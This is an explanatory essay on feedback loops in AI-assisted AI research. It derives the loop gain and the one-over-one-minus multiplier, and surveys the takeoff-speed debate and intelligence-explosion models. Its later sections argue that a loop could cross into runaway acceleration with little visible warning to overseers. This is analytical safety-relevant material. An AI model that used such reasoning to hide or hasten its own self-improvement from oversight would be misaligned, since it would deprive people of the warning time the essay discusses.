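# Feedback from AI-assisted research below the self-improvement threshold

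## AI that helps build AI, and the dispute over takeoff

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help with the research that produces better AI systems. A laboratory's current models write code, run experiments and track down faults for the people building its next models, which will in turn help build their successors. This creates a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research brings better AI sooner. Mathematicians, economists and AI researchers have argued for decades over whether such a loop must eventually lead to runaway progress, and how much warning people would get if it did.

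### What AI research consists of

A large AI model gets its abilities from a training run, a computation lasting weeks or months that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on text and practice problems. Much of AI research looks for changes that will make the next run produce a better model, or an equally good one with less computation. Researchers come up with an idea, such as a new way of scoring the model's attempts at a problem, then write the code, try it on a small scale and read the results. Ideas that do well in these tests go into a full training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of work inside its own laboratory, divides this process into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running, analysing and communicating. A failure in any phase can delay the others.

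Part of the progress is in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training computation it takes to reach a given level of capability. As a simple measure of this, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

By late 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, were writing most of the code at the leading companies. In October, agents at OpenAI finished 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure was 23% in March, though staff had since changed which tasks they delegated. People still set the priorities and judged which results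 to pursue, but that division of work is also changing. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A whole project, from idea to working result, is harder for agents than its parts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models, both since superseded, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that neither model had seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after correcting for how much it slowed training.

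### How the loop runs

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the loop in two halves. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, because a company can run many copies of a good model. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

Loops of this kind are old. Better computer chips run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design better chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work the product itself could come to do. Human engineers still do most of the work on chips, but each improvement in AI can raise the share of research that machines carry out, so the next improvement speeds up more of the process than the last one did. The AI loop can also run faster, because a company can use a better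 model for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas a better chip requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

Several things limit this feedback loop. Easy discoveries come first, and later ones take more effort. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and adding researchers, whether human or AI, does not by itself increase either. Some tasks may be hard to automate and slow the work that depends on them. Some steps also take a long time however capable the AI agents are, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more.

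### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good published the classic argument that such a loop must run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

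The last step of Good's argument does not follow. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one that is 5% better again, the next manages 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. Every machine builds a better one, without end, but quality levels off at about 21% above the first machine. To get an explosion, Good also needs the premise that returns do not diminish too fast, so that each improvement adds enough research ability to make up for the greater difficulty of the next. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers added a premise of this sort, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

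Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence as an example of treating automation as sufficient for an explosion, and they give reasons for doubt. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has required ever more research effort. Past progress in software and AI algorithms shows the same pattern, leaving out any help from AI itself. This evidence against Good is weaker than it may look, because AI adds to the research effort that improves it, while a crop like wheat does not. The question is whether AI adds enough. Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, but the historical record does not refute his conclusion.

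A feedback loop in AI research can exist, and matter, well before anyone builds Good's ultraintelligent machine or an intelligence explosion begins. The agents of 2026 already help build their successors, even though they fail at some research tasks that experienced people can do.

### Recursive self-improvement and the loop gain

All this is usually called recursive self-improvement, a phrase that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s. It now has at least three meanings, which is why researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, stopped using it as a technical term. Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply it to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Anthropic's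 *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has since used the phrase for both a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories begins to compound (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

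Something can count as recursive self-improvement in one of these senses but not in another. A laboratory could fully automate its research and still slow down, if each discovery were so much harder than the last that its better machines could not keep up. Growth could also become super-exponential while people still did part of the work, if the machines' part fed back strongly enough. Someone who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore be reporting something trivial or momentous. The technical literature is also ambiguous. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" conflate fundamentally different ambitions, from a model revising its own output to a system conducting AI research.

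The term "intelligence explosion" has also shifted in meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for AI compressing years of progress into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

Whether progress runs away depends on the strength of the feedback, which is measured by the loop gain, *r*. This is the percentage of further AI improvement that a 1% improvement produces by feeding back into AI research, after allowing for rising difficulty. In the line of machines above, every step was half the size of the one before, so the loop gain is 0.5.

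The threshold is a loop gain of one. Above it, the loop is supercritical, and AI progress accelerates even if no outside inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. The outside inputs are researchers, computing power and money, so far as their growth has causes other than the loop. Below the threshold, the loop is subcritical, and the rate of progress would decline if those inputs stopped growing. They have been growing fast, however, and a subcritical loop amplifies the effect of that growth, so AI improves faster than it would with the same inputs and no feedback.

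### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world. People who expect a slow takeoff think years of visible, growing acceleration will come first, while those who expect a fast one think most of the change will come abruptly, with little warning. Scott Alexander traces the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that an AI revolution would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

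To make the dispute testable, Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In a slow takeoff, the world would therefore spend several years growing at an unprecedented rate before growth became faster still. He expected a slow takeoff but put the chance of a fast one at about a third.

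The names can mislead. A slow takeoff does not mean that AI matters later. Christiano's point was that weaker systems would already have large effects, so that AI would change the world sooner than on the rival view. (Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay in 2021, called this way of putting it disingenuous.)

The dispute matters because the speed of takeoff affects how much people can learn before AI becomes dangerous. In a slow takeoff, according to Astral Codex Ten, people can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes dangerous. They can study AI systems slightly below human level and correct mistakes, and governments have time to act, though with the usual muddle of politics. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI may arrive while conventional opinion still places it thirty years away. Safety measures have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on systems of comparable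 power.

World output is an imperfect measure of takeoff speed. The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but has no major effect on the economy until it is close to the transformative level. Output could then skip the four-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast even though AI had developed slowly. Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy avoids this problem by measuring the technology itself. It defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them.

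Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from the broad ones on which most economic effects depend. The distinction matters for a feedback loop that runs inside a handful of companies, because narrow capabilities could improve rapidly while the rest of the economy carried on much as before. A laboratory that tracks its own progress might then see an acceleration that does not show up in growth statistics.

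Loop gain lets us state the old dispute over takeoff more precisely, as a question of whether the approach to the threshold must be visible or the last years before it could look like ordinary progress. A steady subcritical loop multiplies the rate of progress by 1/(1 - *r*), which is two at a loop gain of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. If the gain rises slowly over many years, then well before the threshold AI progress should be several times faster than it otherwise would be, and somebody should notice. But the multiplier describes a loop that has had time to settle, and the gain might instead climb from a low value to above one before the extra speed appears.

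## The loop gain and the one-over-one-minus formula

At a loop gain of *r*, a 1% improvement in a laboratory's models brings a further improvement of *r*%. That improvement feeds back in its turn and yields *r* times *r*, or *r*², per cent, and so on round the loop. In the end the original 1% has become

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …

per cent. To find the total, call it *S*. Multiplying every term by *r* gives the same series without its first term, so *S* - *rS* = 1, and therefore *S* = 1/(1 - *r*).

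The feedback multiplier, one over one minus the loop gain, rises from 2 at a loop gain of 0.5 to 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The curve gets much steeper as the loop gain approaches 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the multiplier only from 2 to 2.5, while an estimate of 0.9 ± 0.05 is compatible with a multiplier anywhere from about 7 to 20.

At a loop gain of exactly one, each trip round the loop adds another 1% and the total grows without limit. Above one, each trip adds more than the last. The formula then gives a negative number (-2 at a loop gain of 1.5), which is meaningless because solving *S* - *rS* = 1 for *S* is valid only if the series has a finite sum.

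The series follows one improvement through the loop, but laboratories make new ones all the time. If feedback multiplies each improvement by the same factor, it should multiply the overall rate of progress by that factor too. This needs a derivation, because whether it holds depends on how quickly research gets harder and on what happens to the inputs.

### Research that gets harder

Many recent models of AI feedback start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

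d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1 - β)

*A* is the level of technology, which for present purposes is algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount by which it rises per unit of time. *R* is research effort, the work of human researchers and of anything that stands in for them. (Some versions put a constant in front, which makes no difference to what follows.)

The parameters λ and β describe two kinds of diminishing returns in research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains λ, which is at most one, as the "stepping-on-toes" effect, in which people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research effort speeds up progress by only about 52%. β is the "fishing-out" effect, and it is greater than zero because later ideas are harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence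 Explosion*, gives two examples of AI discoveries that researchers have already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

Dividing both sides by *A* turns the equation into one for the growth rate of technology, *g*(*A*):

*g*(*A*) = *R*^λ / *A*^β

With β at 0.8, a doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate to 57% of what it was, unless research effort rises to compensate. For growth to stay steady, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth of *R* must equal β times the growth of *A*. Hence, on a steady path,

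*g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *g*(*R*)

The path is also stable. If technology grows faster than this, the bottom of the fraction outruns the top and growth falls back; if it grows more slowly, growth picks up. Cunningham and colleagues call λ/β the return to research. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.8 it is 0.75, so research effort growing at 40% a year produces technology growing at 30%. (All such rates here are continuously compounded, so that they add up exactly.)

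The same ratio gives the long-run effect of a permanent increase in effort. Tadepalli integrates Jones's equation to show that *A*^β grows with the accumulated total of *R*^λ. If research effort is 1% higher from now on, *A* therefore ends up λ/β per cent higher than it would have been, or 0.75% in the example.

### Adding the feedback

So far nothing connects *A* back to *R*. Now let research effort grow for two reasons. Outside inputs, such as newly hired researchers, make it grow at a rate *n*. Better AI adds a further *s* times the growth of *A*, where *s* is the percentage by which research effort rises when *A* rises by 1%. Its size depends mainly on how much of the research AI can do. Then

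*g*(*R*) = *n* + *s* × *g*(*A*)

and putting this into the steady-path equation gives

*g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × (*n* + *s* × *g*(*A*))

The growth of *A* now appears on both sides. Collecting it on the left gives

*g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *n* / (1 - *r*), with *r* = *s*λ/β

Without feedback, *s* is zero and technology grows at (λ/β) × *n*. With feedback it grows 1/(1 - *r*) times as fast.

In the running example, outside inputs grow at 40% a year and technology grows at 30% without feedback. If *s* is two thirds, the loop gain is 0.5. The 30% growth in technology adds 20 percentage points to the growth of research effort, which adds another 15 points to the growth of technology, then another 7.5, and so on, for a total of 60%. This is the same geometric series as before, with growth rates in place of single improvements. As a check, research effort now grows at 80% a year (40 from outside and 40 from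 better AI), and technology grows three quarters as fast, which is 60%.

The quantity *s*λ/β also matches the verbal definition of the loop gain. A 1 per cent improvement in *A* raises research effort by *s* per cent, which leaves *A* *s*λ/β per cent higher in the long run. Dividing by β accounts for rising difficulty. If AI helps research equally in two fields but β is twice as large in one, the loop gain in that field is half as large.

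### When training compute grows as well

Besides developing better algorithms, laboratories improve models by using more training compute, the computation that goes into a training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of four or five a year since 2010. They treat a model's capability as depending on effective compute, the product *A* × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency therefore has the same effect as ten times the compute.

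Since it is capable models that help with research, and not efficient algorithms as such, research effort now responds to the growth of both. The equation for *A* becomes

*g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *n* + *r* × (*g*(*A*) + *g*(*T*))

Adding *g*(*T*) to each side and collecting terms gives

*g*(*A*) + *g*(*T*) = ((λ/β) × *n* + *g*(*T*)) / (1 - *r*)

The numerator is the combined growth without feedback, so the multiplier applies exactly to the growth of effective compute but only roughly to the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

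The formula gives the speedup in effective compute, and algorithmic progress can speed up much more. Suppose that without feedback efficiency would double once a year and compute twice, making three doublings of effective compute. A loop gain of 0.5 raises the total to six. Compute still supplies two of them, so efficiency must supply four, and algorithmic progress is four times as fast as it would be without feedback, rather than twice as fast as the formula would suggest. The extra speedup comes from the added compute, which makes models better at research on algorithms. Someone who saw the rate of algorithmic progress quadruple and applied the formula to it directly would infer a loop gain of 0.75 instead of 0.5. The difference is smaller at a loop gain of 0.1, where efficiency would grow a third faster than without feedback and the formula gives a ninth.

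Combined growth is also closer to what benchmarks measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of effective compute, and the relationship has held over a wide range of training runs. Doubling the growth rate of effective compute would therefore double the yearly gain on the index, for example from about 13 points with three doublings a year to about 27 with six.

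This all assumes that efficiency and compute are interchangeable, which may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence from work led by Hans Gundlach that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. They describe an extreme possibility in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. If compute stopped growing, capability would stagnate however good the algorithms became. They also offer a milder explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected large runs, and would have looked for something else if compute had been fixed.

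AI may also contribute to the growth of compute, by helping to design chips or earning the money to buy them, which would create a second loop. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) calculates the combined strength of several loops by adding their separate values of *r*. The multipliers do not add, however: a loop gain of 0.5 alone doubles the rate of progress, and one of 0.4 alone multiplies it by about 1.7, but together they make 0.9 and multiply it by ten. Two subcritical loops with gains of 0.6 and 0.5 are supercritical together, because their gains sum to 1.1.

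Adding the loop gains works when all the loops feed the same quantity. A more tangled network requires a matrix of the effects of each part on the others, but the result is similar. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies this calculation to competing laboratories that learn from each other. If each of two laboratories has a loop gain of 0.6 from its own improvements and a further 0.5 from its rival's, their joint gain is 1.1, although neither could pass the threshold alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to the whole economy. In its simulation, fully automating software research while automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a mathematical singularity, where the model's output becomes infinite.

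### If outside inputs stop growing

The formula compares two cases, one with feedback and one without, in which outside inputs grow at the same steady rate. If that growth stops, a subcritical loop slows down because there is no outside growth left to multiply.

With outside inputs constant, research effort grows only because *A* grows, and *A*'s growth rate is proportional to *A*^(-β(1 - *r*)). In Tadepalli's form of this result, a 1% rise in *A* changes the growth rate by β(*r* - 1) per cent, which is negative below the threshold. In the running example, where β is 0.8 and the loop gain is 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 1.32 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the fifth takes three years and the tenth twelve. Feedback still helps, because without it the factor would be 1.74.

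In this regime, technology keeps improving without limit, but at a falling percentage rate, so Cunningham and colleagues' description of it as "fizzling out" is slightly too strong. A laboratory with a constant staff keeps adding new work to the loop, so its technology doesn't level off as Good's line of machines did. Each of those machines added half as much as the last, and nothing new entered the loop after the first improvement.

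At a loop gain of one, with inputs still fixed, every doubling takes as long as the last. Davidson and colleagues explain why the threshold is one using a system that has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests two of them, so that its inputs grow by 1%. Once it has 400 units of input, it must produce 40 units of output to keep growing by 1% at the same rate of reinvestment. Growth slows if doubling the inputs yields less than double the output, and accelerates if it yields more.

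Their example of a loop with *r* above one is the human population before 2000. More people grew more food and thought of better ways to farm, and the larger harvests supported still more people. The doubling from 200 million took about 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. World population has not doubled since. They expect any accelerating process to end this way, as returns fall and *r* drops below one.

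The threshold has a different effect when outside inputs are growing. At a loop gain of one, the growth rate of *A* rises by λ*n* a year, or 24% in the running example, so it doubles about every three years. The formula gives infinity because *A* has no steady growth rate.

Outside inputs are currently growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Some of this growth may itself result from AI progress. If a laboratory buys chips with money that better models earned, the purchase is part of an economic feedback loop, and counting it as an outside input understates the loop gain. According to the same paper, most of the laboratories' spending still comes from investors, but they are paying for what they expect the models to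 earn, so this money also depends partly on AI progress.

The formula also holds only if *r* is constant. AI may come to help with more of the research, which raises *s*, or a field may run low on ideas, which raises β. Burtsev models the second possibility with a research frontier that gets harder to push as it nears a limit. On his illustrative curve, the rate at which progress hardens is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 four fifths of the way there. A feedback strength of 5 would then give loop gains of 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5 at those points, so the loop would pass from supercritical to subcritical even if the AI's help did not weaken. While *r* is changing, 1/(1 - *r*) gives the rate towards which progress is moving, and progress takes time to reach it.

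### Uplift, loop gain and multiplier

Laboratories usually report uplift rather than the loop gain or the multiplier. Uplift is how many times faster research goes now with AI tools than it would without them, and it is easy to mistake high uplift for strong feedback.

Before the laboratory in the running example has any feedback, its technology grows at 30% a year. It then adopts AI tools that make its research effort four times as productive but never improve. Growth jumps to about 69% a year, then sinks back to 30% as the laboratory works through the easier problems more quickly and is left with harder ones. Its technology ends up at 2.8 times the level it would otherwise have reached, about three and a half years ahead of schedule. Its uplift is still four, as any honest survey of its staff would show, but its loop gain is zero and its feedback multiplier is one.

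The loop gain can be high even when uplift is low. If tools make research only 1.2 times as productive, but all of that benefit came from the latest 10% improvement in *A*, then *s* is about 1.9 and the loop gain is about 1.4. The loop stays supercritical as long as further improvements help as much as that one did. The loop gain depends on how much uplift rises with each improvement, and the current level of uplift is weak evidence of that.

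Cunningham and colleagues make the conversion from real figures, calculating that a one-point gain on the ECI would have to raise research effort by about 15% for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold uplift from a Claude model in 2026. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than the model of February 2025, when uplift was close to nothing, so the gain was about 9% a point. On these figures the loop gain is a little under 0.6 and the multiplier is a little over two, even though the uplift is four. If the same uplift had come within eight points, the gain would have been about 19% a point, and the loop would have been past the threshold.

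They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only engineers' own work, which is one input to research, so the true gain over that period was probably even lower.

Fast progress, like high uplift, is a poor guide to the loop gain. Burtsev shows that more researchers or more computing power can speed up progress without changing whether the loop is subcritical. In the running example, a laboratory with a loop gain of 0.5 and outside inputs growing at 40% a year improves at 60% a year. A laboratory with no feedback improves at the same rate if its outside inputs grow at 80% a year. Their progress would be identical until the outside inputs stopped growing. The laboratory without feedback would then slow down more sharply.

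A feedback multiplier is also harder to measure than uplift. An experimenter can measure uplift by taking AI tools away from half of a group of researchers and timing both halves. The multiplier compares the actual world with one in which AI never helped to improve AI, and no one can run that comparison as an experiment.

### One threshold, several notations

Recent papers measure the feedback in different ways and sometimes use the same letter for different things. Ord writes d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *k* is a constant. He assumes that AI does all the research and that its labour grows in proportion to *A*, so *s* is one and *r* is 1 + λ - β. Cunningham and colleagues use a "total elasticity", the percentage by which d*A*/d*t* rises when *A* rises by 1%, counting both the feedback and the growing difficulty. In the symbols used here it is 1 - β + *s*λ, which equals Ord's *r* when *s* is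 one. Burtsev borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and defines it as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If capability is measured by the logarithm of *A*, this number is *s*λ divided by β, which is the loop gain.

The values below are for the running example (λ = 0.6, β = 0.8, *s* = 2/3), except where a measure assumes *s* = 1.

| Measure | Formula | Value | Can replace *r* in 1/(1 - *r*)? |
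|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain | *s*λ/β | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reproduction number, Burtsev | *s*λ/β | 0.5 | Yes |
| "Efficiency returns", Tadepalli | *s*λ/β | 0.5 | Yes, if efficiency is the bottleneck |
| *r*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) | λ/β, with *s* at one | 0.75 | Only when *s* is one |
| Total elasticity, Cunningham and colleagues | 1 - β + *s*λ | 0.6 | No |
| Exponent, Ord | 1 + λ - β, with *s* at one | 0.8 | No |

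(The condition on efficiency arises because Tadepalli has a second ratio for how fast AI takes over new research tasks, and the smaller of the two governs growth in the long run.)

All six put the threshold at one. The conditions *s*λ > β, *s*λ/β > 1 and 1 - β + *s*λ > 1 are equivalent, so any of them will show whether progress can run away. Below the threshold, the loop gain, *r* = *s*λ/β, and the total elasticity, 1 - β + *s*λ, differ unless β is one. The total elasticity falls short of one by β - *s*λ = β(1 - *r*), which is β times the loop gain's shortfall.

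Using the total elasticity in the formula instead of the loop gain can cause large errors. If the loop gain is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the total elasticity is 0.9, and the formula would give a tenfold speed-up when the true one is twofold. If β is 3, the total elasticity is -0.5, and the same mistake would make helpful feedback appear to slow research by a third. The total elasticity does determine how technology grows when outside inputs are fixed. At a value of 0.5, as Ord notes for his exponent, technology grows with the square of time. But that curve is compatible with a loop gain of 0.5 and a β of 1, with 0.75 and 2, or with 0.9 and 5, and the multipliers in these cases are two, four and ten.

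Cunningham and colleagues also give the ratio form, as the return to research times the response of research effort to capability times the response of capability to efficiency. In a footnote, they use "loop gain" for the product of only the last two, which is *s*. Their *s* equals the loop gain as defined here only when the return to research is one, as they assume in their calculation.

The ratio is the right quantity for the multiplier because it does not depend on the scale used to measure technology. As Tadepalli points out, the level of technology has no natural units, so data can fix β only relative to a chosen scale. Suppose a researcher measures technology by the square of *A*. A 1% rise on the new scale is only half as large an advance, so *s* and β both halve, while λ stays the same. The loop gain is still 0.5 and the multiplier is still two. But if β was originally one, the total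 elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and using it in the formula would turn a twofold speed-up into a fourfold one, even though only the scale has changed.

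## How long the extra speed takes to appear

The feedback multiplier, 1/(1 - *r*), is the speed-up that a subcritical loop eventually reaches. Progress is still at its old rate when feedback begins, and a large multiplier takes many cycles of the loop to build up.

### From the old rate of progress to the new one

Jones's equation gives the path as well as the destination. Taking logarithms of its growth-rate form, *g*(*A*) = *R*^λ / *A*^β, and following the change over time gives

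growth of *g*(*A*) = λ × *g*(*R*) - β × *g*(*A*)

Research effort grows at a rate *n* from outside inputs and by *s* × *g*(*A*) from better AI, so

growth of *g*(*A*) = λ*n* - β(1 - *r*) × *g*(*A*)

Suppose a laboratory has been improving at a steady rate without feedback, and at time zero AI starts to help, with a constant loop gain of *r*. Solving the equation shows that after *t* years its rate of progress, as a multiple of the old one, is

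1/(1 - *r* + *r*e^(-*at*)), with *a* = λ*n*

This equals one at time zero and, below the threshold, approaches 1/(1 - *r*) as the exponential term shrinks to zero. The denominator equals 1 - *r*(1 - e^(-*at*)), so progress at time *t* is as fast as if only a fraction 1 - e^(-*at*) of the loop gain had taken effect.

If outside inputs triple every year and λ and β are both 0.5, then *a* is 0.55, and 42% of the loop gain has appeared after one year, 67% after two and 89% after four. Tripling is close to current rates. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Setting λ equal to β follows Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling, which makes the return to research equal to one.

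| Loop gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.14 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.61 | 2.50 | 3.66 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1.87 | 3.75 | 8.95 | 45 | Infinite after about 4.4 years |

With a loop gain of 0.9, progress eventually becomes ten times faster, but it takes four years to reach half of that speed-up and another four to reach nine tenths of it. With a gain of 0.99, the eventual speed-up is a hundredfold, and reaching half of it takes more than eight years. A large speed-up therefore requires the loop gain to stay just below the threshold for a long time.

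The two loops on either side of the threshold look alike at first. After a year, the loop at 0.9 has sped progress up by 61% and the loop at 1.1 by 87%. Benchmarks measure accumulated progress, where the gap is smaller. In that first year, the loop at 0.9 produces about 15½ months' worth of progress at the old rate, and the loop at 1.1 about 16½. Either speedup would be noticeable compared with the past, but telling the two loops apart would require very good measurements.

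The two loops look alike at first because most of their early acceleration comes from growth in outside inputs, which at time zero pushes the rate of progress up by 55% a year. Without feedback, rising difficulty cancels all of this, which is why progress was steady before. At a loop gain of 0.9, feedback offsets most of the difficulty and leaves 5 points of drag, so the rate rises by 50% a year. At 1.1, feedback more than offsets the difficulty and adds 5 points, so the rate rises by 60% a year. These small terms grow in proportion to the rate of progress, and eventually they make it level off at a gain of 0.9 and go to infinity at 1.1.

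The size of the eventual speedup depends on the ratio λ/β, but how soon it appears depends on λ itself, and only the ratio can be estimated from growth rates in a steady period. If λ and β were both 0.25, the loop gain could be the same, but every date in the table would be twice as far away, and if both were 1, every date would be half as far away. The speedup also takes longer to appear when outside inputs grow more slowly, because *a* is the product of λ and *n*.

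Because of this delay, estimates of the return to research are likely to be too low while feedback is taking hold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, and warn that this method will stop working if feedback pushes progress off its steady path. In the example with a loop gain of 0.9, research effort starts growing 1.9 times as fast as soon as AI begins to help, while technology is still improving at its old rate. The method then gives a return of 0.53 instead of the true value of 1, and a loop gain of 0.47 instead of 0.9. Two years later the same method would still give only 0.69.

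### When the loop gain climbs

Assuming that the loop gain switches on at full strength is a simplification, because AI tools improve gradually and the gain would more plausibly rise with them. A laboratory might settle at a loop gain of 0.3, with the same inputs as before, and then see the gain rise in a straight line to one over *D* years. The same equation then gives the speed of progress when the gain reaches one as *aD*/(1 - e^(-*aD*)) times the starting speed.

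| Length of the climb | Speed-up by the crossing |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.14 |
| 1 year | 1.30 |
| 2 years | 1.65 |
| 5 years | 2.9 |

These figures come from solving Jones's equation for this case and do not appear in any published paper. The speed-ups do not depend on the starting value, so a steady climb from 0.6 over the same period would give the same results.

In all four cases, the settled formula overstates the speed-up as the loop gain approaches the threshold. In the five-year climb, progress is about 2.1 times its starting speed when the gain passes 0.9, whereas a settled loop would have reached seven times. The climb would have to take about eighteen years for progress to be ten times as fast when the gain crosses the threshold. The formula's infinite multiplier at the threshold never appears because the gain is near one too briefly.

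A one-year climb to the threshold would leave little evidence. Over that year the laboratory would make about 9% more progress than at its starting speed, putting it roughly five weeks ahead. If the gain kept rising at the same pace, progress would be 1.9 times its starting speed six months after the gain crossed the threshold and 4.7 times after a year. A five-year climb would be hard to miss, because progress would become nearly three times as fast.

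The calculation leaves out the immediate effect of automation, which would make the speed-up more visible. The loop gain rises mainly because AI takes over more research tasks, and this adds to research effort straight away, before any resulting improvement feeds back into research. With λ at 0.5, automation that raised effective research effort by half would immediately speed up progress by 22%. The gain can hardly rise from 0.3 to one without a lot of added effort of this kind, so the speed-ups in the table are probably too low for the cases where the gain rises quickly and the feedback has had little time to take effect.

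### Crossing the threshold with a delay

Another omission works the other way, making the equations so far overstate the early speedup. They assume that a better algorithm helps researchers as soon as it exists, but in practice someone has to test it, train a model with it and put the model to work. If this generation time is half a year, loop gains of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 make progress only 1.15, 1.24 and 1.30 times as fast after one year. After two years, the multiplier is about 1.75 for a gain of 0.9 and about 2.0 for a gain of 1.1, compared with 2.5 and 3.75 without the delay. The delay does not change the multiplier that subcritical loops eventually reach.

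Burtsev builds such a delay into his model and asks what becomes of a small disturbance, such as a lucky discovery that puts a laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. If *x* is the size of the lead and τ the generation time, then, with his reproduction number written as the loop gain,

d*x*/d*t* = *h* × (*r* × *x*(*t* - τ) - *x*(*t*))

Here *h* is the speed of progress times the rate at which further progress gets harder. Rising difficulty wears the lead away at the rate *h*, while the loop adds to it in proportion to how large it was one generation time ago. Close to the threshold, the growth rate of the lead is approximately

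*h*(*r* - 1) / (1 + *hr*τ)

This rate passes smoothly through zero as *r* passes one. With *h* at 0.55, its value when feedback starts in the worked example, and a generation time of half a year, a lead grows by about 4% a year at a loop gain of 1.1 and takes sixteen years to double. At a loop gain of 0.9, a lead takes about as long to halve. Faster progress raises *h* and shortens these times.

Burtsev concludes from this that a system can become supercritical before any acceleration is visible. He is right that the crossing itself produces no visible change. But the formula describes a disturbance to the path, and the path may already be accelerating because a strong subcritical loop is amplifying growing outside inputs. The formula also assumes that the loop gain changes slowly compared with the disturbance, so it does not apply when the gain climbs fast, which is when a crossing is hardest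 to notice.

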